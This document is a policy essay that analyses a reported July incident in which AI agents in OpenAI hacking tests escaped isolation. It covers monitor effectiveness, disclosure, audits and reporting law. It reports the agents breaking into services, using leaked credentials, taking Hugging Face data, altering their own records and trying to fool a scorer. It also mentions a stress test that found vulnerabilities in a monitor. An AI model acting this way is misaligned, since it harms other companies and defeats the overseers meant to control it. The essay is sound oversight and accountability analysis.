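> There is a 12 to 58 percent chance that the monitor would have prevented the breach, with a best estimate of 29 percent. The monitor would likely (60 to 90 percent) have paged the security team before 04:38 UTC on July 10. By then agents had been reaching the internet for two days, had run code in a Modal customer's workload and had used leaked credentials to store files on another company's service. Many wrote openly about what they were doing. The evidence that this monitor would have paged staff about it is grade 1. OpenAI has not published when the first page would have gone out, or how many harmless runs would have set off a page that week. If the page had gone out, staff would likely (50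 to 80 percent) have halted the hacking tests before agents took data from Hugging Face. They let a test continue after an accurate alert in June, but by July 8 they had also dealt with a serious break-in. The evidence is grade 2, mainly OpenAI's timeline of its earlier responses. OpenAI has not explained the June decision or said who had the authority to stop a test. If staff had halted the tests, there is a 40 to 80 percent chance that no OpenAI agent would have taken non-public data from Hugging Face by the end of July. Most of the uncertainty is about how long the halt would have lasted. The evidence is grade 2, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart on July 7, or why.

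The reviewer gets the overall range by multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together, and the best estimate by multiplying 75, 65 and 60 percent. These figures are all judgements based on public facts, and another careful reviewer could defend different ones. The reviewer reports both the chance that the measure would have prevented the incident and the chance that it would not because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, people react differently to a chance of dying and the equivalent chance of surviving. They also suggest that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

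OpenAI's own sentence is fairly well supported, since the page probably would have gone out in time. It is "unlikely" on the intelligence scale that the breach would have been prevented, though many readers will draw that conclusion from the sentence. Adding the new 30-minute rule would help. If it raised the chance of a halt to 85 percent, the best estimate of the chance of prevention would be 38 percent.

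The alert should be the easiest part for outsiders to judge, but they can see little of the agents' reasoning. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report quotes essentially none of it.

### Finding the assumption that matters most

ODNI asks analysts to state any "linchpin" assumption in an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. A reviewer can look for this assumption by moving one estimate at a time from the bottom of its range to the top, while keeping the others at their best estimates.

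| Estimate moved | From and to | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The page goes out in time | 60% to 90% | 23% to 35% |
| Staff halt the tests | 50% to 80% | 23% to 36% |
| No breach follows by another route or after a restart | 40% to 80% | 20% to 39% |

OpenAI's claim covers only the alert, which matters least. Even if the alert were certain, the chance of prevention would rise only to 39 percent. Axios reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, and a better monitor helps mainly with the signs OpenAI missed.

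The last estimate matters most, and it depends largely on whether staff would have kept the tests off. The reviewer put the chance of avoiding a breach at 90 percent if the halt had lasted until August, and at 30 percent if it had been short, like the one on July 5. The 30 percent includes the chance that the monitor would have paged staff again after the restart. The reviewer had no idea which halt was more likely, so weighted them equally and got 60 percent.

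The reviewer can now say in advance that disclosing the record of how OpenAI decided to restart the tests on July 7 would change the verdict.

- If it shows that safety staff reviewed the agents' behaviour and could have refused, the chance of a lasting halt rises to 80 percent and the chance of prevention to 38 percent.
- If it shows that staff treated the matter as a software flaw they had fixed, the chance of a lasting halt falls to 20 percent and the chance of prevention to 20 percent.

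Writing down beforehand how confident you would be if a new disclosure supported the verdict, and how confident if it undercut it, makes it harder to explain away an awkward document later. It also lets you check your current estimate, which has to lie between the two. A reviewer who would become more confident whatever OpenAI published should already be more confident.

The time of the first page in a rerun would show whether the paging claim is true, but it might not change the verdict on prevention much. If that page came at noon on July 10, OpenAI's "more than a day" would be false, but staff would still have had more than 16 hours to stop the tests.

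### Signs of an overconfident verdict

Companies and critics both write verdicts that are surer than their evidence. Four signs are easy to spot:

- It names one cause. OpenAI itself blames impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents, missing safeguards, software flaws and a weak response to early warnings. Anyone who says that fixing one of these would have been enough has to explain why the others would not have led to a breach anyway.
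- It gives one number without a range, as OpenAI does with its hundredfold drop.
- It considers no rival explanation. The monitor may do well on the July transcripts because OpenAI used hindsight to improve its recall for this kind of behaviour. The production safeguards may look effective because they would have blocked the test itself.
- It doesn't say what evidence is missing. In the September post OpenAI names no test that it was unable to run, though it had locked away the model that did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues were more careful, since they hedged their guess about the classifiers and said that the question was outside their remit.

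## The least a company would have to disclose

A reviewer working from public facts can say only that the chance of OpenAI's monitor preventing the July breach was somewhere between 12 and 58 percent. Most of what would narrow that range is in OpenAI's files, and little of it is long or secret. The least a company should disclose is whatever outsiders need to judge each step of a prevention claim. That comes to six items, each of which answers a question:

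1. A dated timeline of what the AI system did and what staff did. When could someone still have stepped in?
2. Which safety measures were on, where and in which version, along with the AI's instructions. What exactly would the proposed measure have changed?
3. Every relevant alert or staff warning, and what people did about it. Would they have acted on one more?
4. How the company chose the records behind its findings, and how much of the activity they cover. Would evidence against the claim have turned up?
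5. The results of every rerun, with the false alarm rate and results from uneventful runs. Would the measure have flagged the incident, and would the flag have stood out?
6. The terms of any outside review, and what the company removed from it. Which conclusions did outsiders actually check?

The list leaves out model weights, training data and complete transcripts. An investigator would want those to explain why the agents behaved as they did, but a reviewer doesn't need to know how training produced the behaviour to judge whether staff would have acted on an alert.

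### The decisions staff made

At the end of its technical report, OpenAI lists more than 60 events, timed to the minute. The list is a very good record of what the agents did, but only two of the 58 entries up to July 13 describe anything staff did: opening a security incident on July 5 and bringing the rebuilt service online the next morning. The list omits the June 27 alert, the advice to let the test continue, and the July 7 restart. OpenAI mentions all three elsewhere in the report, with dates but no times, and doesn't explain the advice or the restart.

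A list of alerts should also include what people noticed themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board, a month before the first known security alert. The company should also count harmless alerts to show how much the June 27 alert stood out.

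Legal liability is the strongest reason for a company to withhold this material. A memo explaining why staff let a test continue could become the main exhibit in a negligence case. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help its outside lawyers. American courts often let a company keep private the work that experts do for its lawyers, so some of CrowdStrike's findings might not come out even in a lawsuit.

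As part of the remedy, a company can publish the time of each decision, the role of the person who made it and the reason that person gave at the time, without naming anyone or conceding that the decision was wrong. American federal courts already refuse to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies don't have to fear making one. Legislators could create a similar rule for reruns. It shouldn't cover the June decision itself, since an injured party may have no other way to show what the company knew.

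### What was running, and in which version

A company could easily disclose which version of a monitor it uses and the date it started using that version. This would give away no secrets, and readers could then tell whether the company had changed the monitor since the incident.

Reviewers need the agents' instructions because OpenAI's hundredfold drop comes from comparing its production system prompt with the "lightweight, generic" prompts it uses when testing research models. Forlini noticed that the July prompt was missing from the technical report and asked OpenAI about it, but got no reply. Without that prompt, an outsider can't tell whether the baseline in OpenAI's later test resembled the July agents' instructions.

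Some details are trade secrets. OpenAI's redactions to the METR and Redwood report removed the size of the agents' working budgets, some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, part of a method for handling gaps in the transcripts, and half of one agent's name. None of the six items requires this information. Wijk and colleagues mark the cuts and give "IP" as the reason. This is better than cutting without notice, but a more useful reason would identify the harm that publication could do and when the risk would pass.

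The worry about helping attackers is more serious, at least for alert thresholds and the exact patterns a monitor looks for. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities." METR published the work in October. A list of those vulnerabilities would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. A company can show such details to vetted reviewers immediately and publish them after it replaces the settings. An overall false alarm rate would help an attacker far less than the account of the agents' methods that OpenAI has already published.

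The October findings are also a reason to doubt how well the monitor would work against a model trying to evade it. They matter less for July, because Wijk and colleagues found no agent manipulating its written reasoning.

### Records and privacy

A company has to publish the search rule it used to choose its records and an estimate of what the search missed. Wijk and colleagues published both for their transcripts, using a sample of 100 messages. OpenAI published neither for its test of automatic review, which it ran on "a set of rollouts."

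Users' privacy is a weak objection to disclosing the transcripts in the July case. The agents were taking an internal test, so the transcripts aren't customers' conversations, although they contain credentials and data taken from Hugging Face. Privacy matters much more after an incident like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where the key records are one person's conversations with ChatGPT.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests that incident reports could include redacted logs while companies keep complete ones for investigators. But Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that re-identify people in data with the names removed. For private conversations, a company should probably publish only counts and dates, and let vetted reviewers read the originals on its premises.

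A company also has to keep its records long enough for others to request them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a default period that a company can extend if an incident needs more investigation. In July, OpenAI's rebuild removed the agents' earlier message board from the live service, but OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so those messages may still exist.

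### How many harmless runs are enough

For the paging claim, OpenAI could settle most of the questions about detection with four facts:

- when the first page would have gone out
- what the agent had written or done to trigger it
- how many pages the monitor would have sent by 04:38 UTC on July 10
- how many of those pages concerned agents that were doing nothing wrong

The last figure requires a large random sample of harmless runs from the same hacking test. Suppose again that 20,000 agents were running. If the monitor flags none of 300 harmless runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1 percent, or 200 false flags. If it flags none of 3,000, the rate is unlikely to be above 0.1 percent, or 20 false flags. (These are upper limits at 95 percent confidence, roughly three divided by the number of runs.) Three flags in 3,000 runs would put the rate between about 0.02 and 0.3 percent,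 which would have given staff between 4 and 58 false flags to sort through.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing for twelve AI-assisted searches of some 1,300 very long transcripts and a great deal of other analysis. The searches therefore cost at most about $33,000 each on average, and at that rate one search of 3,000 similar transcripts would cost at most about $77,000. OpenAI's monitor may be cheaper or more expensive to run than those searches. Engineers would have to read only the runs it flagged.

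During the investigation, OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions in the transcripts within its limits on time and computing. This objection turned out to be weaker than it looked, because the investigators built an approximate method themselves during their two later visits. In their largest check, the median error was about 12 seconds, although estimates could be off by hours where the transcripts held few clues.

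Companies should also publish reruns that found nothing, because readers who see only the favourable reruns can't tell how many others there were. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that they were scanning the transcripts with monitors designed to detect severe deception and had found nothing notable so far. This doesn't contradict the paging claim, because the paging monitor looks for much more than deception and the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

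### What published proposals ask for

Several researchers have proposed lists of information that companies should report or keep after an AI incident. The lists are mainly meant to help explain why incidents happen, so they include some of the six items but not others.

Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the exact model and system version, settings that would help someone repeat the run, and details of the tools the agent used. They also want companies to keep complete logs, including the outputs of classifiers and other safeguards, and a record of changes to each model. This information covers the second item well and provides the data needed for reruns. Their lists don't include what staff did about an alert or how often a safeguard flags harmless activity.

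They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices omit the details that would show why the AI complied. Outsiders therefore can't properly assess whether the fix is adequate, just as they can't with OpenAI's monitor.

METR published its proposal on July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask which safeguards were active and whether the company's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. It also wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR and Redwood got only part of that access in August. METR's questions come closer than Ezell and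 colleagues' lists to establishing whether a safety measure would have prevented an incident. The Decoder's article doesn't mention anything in the proposal about alerts that staff dismissed or about false alarms.

A full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months. METR suggests that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and the six items would suit these.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a standard form for mandatory reports. CSET's summary lists the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. These items would help a government compare hundreds of incidents, but they are too general to test a claim about one of them, and the summary doesn't mention reruns. *The need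 for an effective AI incident reporting framework*, a forum post that appears to summarise the same proposal, also lists how long the company took to resolve the incident and what it did to prevent another. A company would naturally make its prevention claim under that last item, so the form should ask for the evidence there too.

CSET also wants an independent agency to look for facts that aren't apparent when a company files its report. In July, these would have included OpenAI's role, which neither company knew about when Hugging Face published its first notice.

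Sidhu and colleagues come closest to covering the third item. They want companies to preserve the organisational background to an incident, such as who could approve or escalate a decision and which safeguards the company had documented. But they discuss monitoring only for systems already in use by the public or customers, and the July agents were taking an internal test.

Requiring more disclosure could discourage companies from volunteering information. OpenAI published far more than it had to, and other companies may publish less after seeing the response. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on case studies from nine industries and concludes that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because punishing companies discourages them from reporting voluntarily. Separate systems for learning and accountability may work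 better. The forum post describes the milder remedy of making some items optional in voluntary reports.

A company could omit rerun results only if it doesn't claim that its new monitor would have prevented the incident. It would lose little by dropping that claim, since readers should give it almost no weight without evidence.

### Who should see what

Most of these objections are weaker if the company doesn't have to show everything to everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed sending safety-critical information to governments and other developers, and key parts of it to independent experts. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. This would protect secrets, but the public would have to trust the agencies, and customers deciding whether to copy a safeguard would learn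 little. A third group, vetted reviewers bound by confidentiality, could check the details and publish their conclusions.

| Item | Public | Vetted reviewers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | times of harmful acts, alerts and staff decisions | the logs behind them | names of the staff involved |
| Measures | what was on, where, version label | settings, thresholds, full instructions | complete change history |
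| Alerts and responses | number, dates, outcomes, summary of reasons | original alerts, and staff messages without names | unredacted messages, interviews |
| Choice of records | search rule, estimated coverage | an index of all runs, to draw their own sample | power to order records kept |
| Reruns | sample sizes, time of first page, false alarm rate | transcripts and a working copy of the monitor | the same, with power to order a repeat |
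| Outside review | terms, and a reason for each redaction | the redacted passages | everything, including drafts |

How much vetted reviewers can establish depends on their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels. Auditors at the first level spend a few weeks or months querying the models, reading a limited set of documents and interviewing key staff. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. They could read OpenAI's explanation of the June 27 decision but would have trouble finding out whether it gave the real reason.

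At the second level, auditors also see records of past incidents and staff decisions, along with samples of test logs, and they repeat some of the company's tests. This lets them catch a company that reports only its favourable results or doesn't follow its own policies. Checking a prevention claim like OpenAI's requires at least this much access, because the claim depends on both a rerun and a judgement about staff.

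Auditors at the third level can examine any system or decision and follow safety-related internal messages as people write them, which would expose most concealment. The fourth level adds logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Such logs would be valuable after an incident like July's, when agents altered some of their own records.

The METR and Redwood review doesn't fully match any of these levels. The investigators had unredacted transcripts, most with small gaps, but they had only a few days on site and worked mainly from the agents' records rather than records of staff decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objects that the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of any financial ties, and standard audit terms so that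 companies can't seek out a lenient auditor.

To protect trade secrets, they recommend monitored devices, work on company premises and "clean rooms," which companies already use to examine each other's confidential data before a merger. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. Some of them work for organisations that do such reviews, including METR, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Still, $1 million is a modest sum for a company that runs tests with tens of thousands of agents, especially when it has just broken into another company's servers.

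In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that the second level would be practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The six items don't require either of the top two levels.

### How OpenAI's report measures up

This table compares OpenAI's technical report with the list. It splits the timeline and the reruns into two parts each, because OpenAI did much better on one part than on the other.

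| Item | Status | What is there, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of the agents' actions | Disclosed | more than 60 events in all, most of them agents' actions |
| Timeline of staff decisions | Partly disclosed | dates of the main ones, few times |
| Measures, versions and instructions | Partly disclosed | what was off; no monitor version, no July prompt |
| Alerts and responses | Partly disclosed | four warnings; no reasons for continuing, no count of other alerts |
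| Choice and coverage of records | Not disclosed | no search rule or coverage for the reruns |
| Rerun results | Partly disclosed | general statements such as "most"; no counts |
| False alarms and uneventful runs | Not disclosed | nothing |
| Terms of outside review | Partly disclosed | METR and Redwood published theirs; nothing on CrowdStrike's |

OpenAI's report was most informative about what the agents did and least informative about what its safeguards would have done. OpenAI had good reason to prioritize the agents' actions, since Hugging Face and other affected companies needed those facts to check their own systems. But it also chose to make claims about its safeguards in the same report.

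The record of how staff handled the earlier warnings would reduce a reviewer's uncertainty most. If it showed that the responders on June 27 would have stopped the test had they known about the administrator-level break-in, and that safety staff reviewed the July 7 restart and could have refused it, the reviewer might put both the chance of a halt and the chance that it lasted at 80 percent. The other estimates would stay at a 75 percent chance that the page goes out in time, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding a breach after a lasting halt or 30 percent after a short one. A halt would then avoid a breach 78 percent of the time, and the overall chance of prevention would rise from 29 to about 47 percent (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.78). If the record instead showed that staff considered such alerts normal and saw the July 5 break-in as a software flaw they had fixed, the chance of a halt might fall to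 50 percent and the chance that it lasted to 20 percent. A halt would then avoid a breach only 42 percent of the time, and the overall chance of prevention would be about 16 percent (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.42).

Disclosing a rerun of the monitor and its false alarm rate would help almost as much. If the rerun raised the chance of a timely page from 75 to 95 percent and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise to about 37 percent. If the monitor had also sent very few false alarms, staff would have been more likely to take the page seriously, and raising the chance of a halt from 65 to 75 percent would bring the estimate to 43 percent. If it had sent hundreds of false alarms that week, the chance of a halt might fall to 40 percent and the estimate to 23 percent, even though OpenAI's claim about the page would be true.

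Third, OpenAI would have to disclose which version of the monitor it used in the rerun and the date of that version, which would take one line. Without this, readers can't tell what the rerun tested or whether OpenAI had already adjusted the monitor using the July transcripts.

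## What current rules and agreements give a reviewer

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the two most relevant laws now in force, don't require a company to publish anything after an incident. Companies report to a government office, which keeps most of what it receives confidential. Everyone else depends on what the company volunteers and on what assessors working inside the company may publish under the terms they negotiated.

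### What companies have to report

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What goes in the report | To whom, and how soon | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | main rules postponed to December 2027 or later | the serious incident and its likely link to the system | national authorities, within 15 days (10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | nothing by right |
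| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | in force | the incident and possible remedies; a voluntary code adds causes and failed safeguards | the EU's AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | nothing by right |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | state emergency office, within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk) | a yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
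| New York's RAISE Act | starts January 1, 2027 | much the same as California's | a new state office, within 72 hours | the office's annual reports |
| US FRONTIER Act | a bill | date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, anything regulators add | the Commerce Department, within 72 hours (police within 24 if lives are at risk) | a yearly anonymised summary, starting by 2028 |

The EU's best-known incident-reporting duty is Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or border control. The European Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products and December 2, 2027, for other high-risk systems.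 Article 73 probably covers almost no systems yet.

Since August 2025, companies like OpenAI have had a separate duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models classed under the Act as a "systemic risk." They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act gives few details about what the report must contain, but a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fills them in. Under the code, companies have five days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

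None of the other rules in the table expressly calls for information about failed safeguards. The code's wording would cover the isolation that the July agents got past. It fits the classifiers and the monitor less well, because they weren't running and so didn't fail. None of the rules calls for a rerun or a false alarm rate.

The July incident may not fall under the EU duty. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which might be enough for the duty to apply. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the damage in July was small.

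Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Such an expert might be able to test a claim like OpenAI's about its monitor. But the Act requires the office to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn only the conclusion, or nothing at all.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers less than its title suggests. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category that might fit the July incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that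 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents did alter some of their records, but they were mostly trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI could make a good case that the law didn't require a report.

One provision of SB 53 applies directly to prevention claims. It bars makers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a company announced that its monitor would have stopped a catastrophe when its own rerun of the incident showed otherwise, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This should deter lying, but a company that sincerely believes a claim based on thin evidence is unlikely to be penalized.

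### The bill in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, but it doesn't define "loss of control." A company would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

By the evening of July 5, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by the evening of July 8, more than two days before any data left Hugging Face's server. The report might still have changed nothing, because the bill sets no deadline for the Commerce Department official who would have to review it, and OpenAI had already restarted its tests on July 7.

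The bill is less useful for judging safeguards, because companies could redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from what they publish under its reporting rules. A monitor is one such mechanism. Companies would have to justify each redaction and give the government the full version. The yearly summary for Congress would leave out the same material.

Its audits would do more, because each of the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to report at least every six months on how well the developer monitors and reduces risk, including any failures found. The organisation would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would have to describe any limits on what it could see. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to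 hire.

HB9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. According to PYMNTS, a competing bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of an incident, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

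If the FRONTIER Act passed, reviewers might also lose the benefit of California's ban on false statements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting, audits and transparency about catastrophic risk, and that this clause is aimed at laws like California's and New York's. The bill has its own ban on false statements, but the only public reports it covers are those developers publish when releasing a model, so it would not cover a claim in a post-mortem. Courts would have to decide whether California's broader ban survived.

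### Assessors inside the companies

The law gives reviewers little, so they depend heavily on voluntary access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access similar to their own employees'. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." It also reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

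Anthropic announced its terms on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It also gave up any veto over their reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Its other assessors get less access and weaker publication rights.

METR does not appear to have published its planned review of the incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. Its home page features its Hugging Face investigation and an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but no report on those incidents. The assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build its own successors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is some evidence that Anthropic lets METR publish unwelcome findings.

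OpenAI followed on November 16, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Apollo test models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI behaves, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models.

OpenAI keeps most of the control over scope. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks on site, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo is testing four claims, one of which is that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt to undermine its developer's controls. That claim is relevant to the July monitor because OpenAI's paging claim depends on readable reasoning.

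Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

None of the announced assessments checks OpenAI's August claims about July. The closest is a second METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on, following the stress test METR published in October. It could show how good the monitor is now, but a reviewer would still need the July transcripts to learn when the monitor would have paged anyone.

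The most serious gap is access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. If the on-call staff who let the June test continue wrote down their reasons, they may well have done so in Slack. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

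**Redaction.** OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo agreed to similar terms, but OpenAI can't ask it to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This seriously limits claims about prevention, because Apollo may be unable to independently establish an employee's explanation of why nobody stopped a test.

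Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the July attackers ran on such a model, so under these terms the public report would omit most of what an assessor learned about the attackers. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. That is better than nobody seeing it, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

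**Delay.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods," and OpenAI can ask assessors to hold back publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes earlier principles in which OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, and researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix one. The case for delay is much weaker for a finding that staff dismissed an alert in June, because publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

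These terms are still an improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. Transluce will now list every request for access and whether OpenAI agreed to it, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but points out that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Both points seem right. Reviewers can learn a lot from an assessor's list of what a company refused, even if the company had every right to refuse.

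### How aviation does it

After a plane crash, the NTSB can investigate without the airline's consent and subpoena records and witnesses. Airliners have to carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the investigators take charge of them. The airline and the manufacturer help with the technical work, but the NTSB writes and publishes the analysis.

Under international rules, the sole purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law supports this by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, though the facts its investigators gather can be used. It also restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings. Under a similar system, the engineers who let OpenAI's test continue in June would have risked less by explaining why.

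Much of this would be hard to copy for AI incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, while two companies took more than a week to realize they were investigating the same AI incident. Flight recorders capture a standard set of measurements, but each AI company decides what its logs contain and how long to keep them. Aircraft designs stay much the same for decades, so a finding about one crash protects thousands of later flights, whereas AI companies replace their models and monitors within months. Investigators can publish the cause of an engine failure without worrying that someone will use it to attack another plane, but a detailed account of how agents got past a monitor could be used in another attack.

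### The Microsoft correction

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel of officials and private experts. It had no power to compel evidence. In April 2024 it published a report on how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials the year before. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, partly by comparing Microsoft with other cloud companies, which had security controls that Microsoft lacked. A reviewer outside OpenAI can't easily make that kind of comparison, because nobody has collected the equivalent information from other AI companies.

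The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of the theft. In September 2023, the company had published a post saying the key had most likely leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. Microsoft later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

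For six months, a reviewer relying on Microsoft's post might reasonably have concluded that better handling of crash dumps would have prevented the theft. However sound the reasoning, that conclusion would have been unsupported, because nobody had shown that the key was stolen through a crash dump. Even a careful reader of the public documents could not have discovered this without access and enough standing to keep asking.

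In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members of the board and of its other advisory committees. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies at the time. The administration didn't need Congress's approval, because an executive order had created the board.

### Should there be a standing investigator?

The best argument for a permanent investigator of AI incidents is that companies now decide whether anyone investigates and on what terms. An investigator with legal powers could ask about the safeguards, draw its own sample of harmless runs and interview the staff who approved the July 7 restart. It could also order a company to preserve records, and perhaps to keep a working copy of a model that the company would rather make inaccessible.

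It could also settle questions that the companies' own accounts leave open, such as what went wrong in the tests Irregular built for Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who could read all three companies' contracts and set-up files might find out in a few days.

A serious objection is that investigations are slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash. At that pace, a report on the July breach would come out in March 2028, and OpenAI was already describing the safeguards for its next model less than two months after the breach. A short factual report within 30 days, the usual target in aviation, would partly solve this. Also, while a rerun of an old monitor may soon be of little use, an explanation of why experienced staff dismissed an accurate alert could be useful for years.

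Staffing would also be difficult because few people can do this work, and AI companies and groups like METR already employ many of them. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring assessors at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage. A public investigator could hire outside specialists for each case, but it would have to check their ties to the companies. It would also hold sensitive material from several companies, making it an obvious target for spies.

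Companies might also volunteer less information, since one facing a compulsory investigation may speak only through its lawyers. Keeping the investigator's conclusions out of court would help, but it would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case. Aviation's compromise, which keeps the conclusions out of court but lets the facts be used, seems reasonable. It would work less well for claims about prevention, because injured people often need the conclusion that a safeguard would have worked.

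The strength of these objections depends on what voluntary access allows. If the assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish findings about dismissed alerts and failed safeguards, a new agency would add less. The early terms aren't encouraging on that point, at least at OpenAI. Access is also least secure after a serious incident, when it matters most, because a company facing lawsuits has a strong reason to restrict it.

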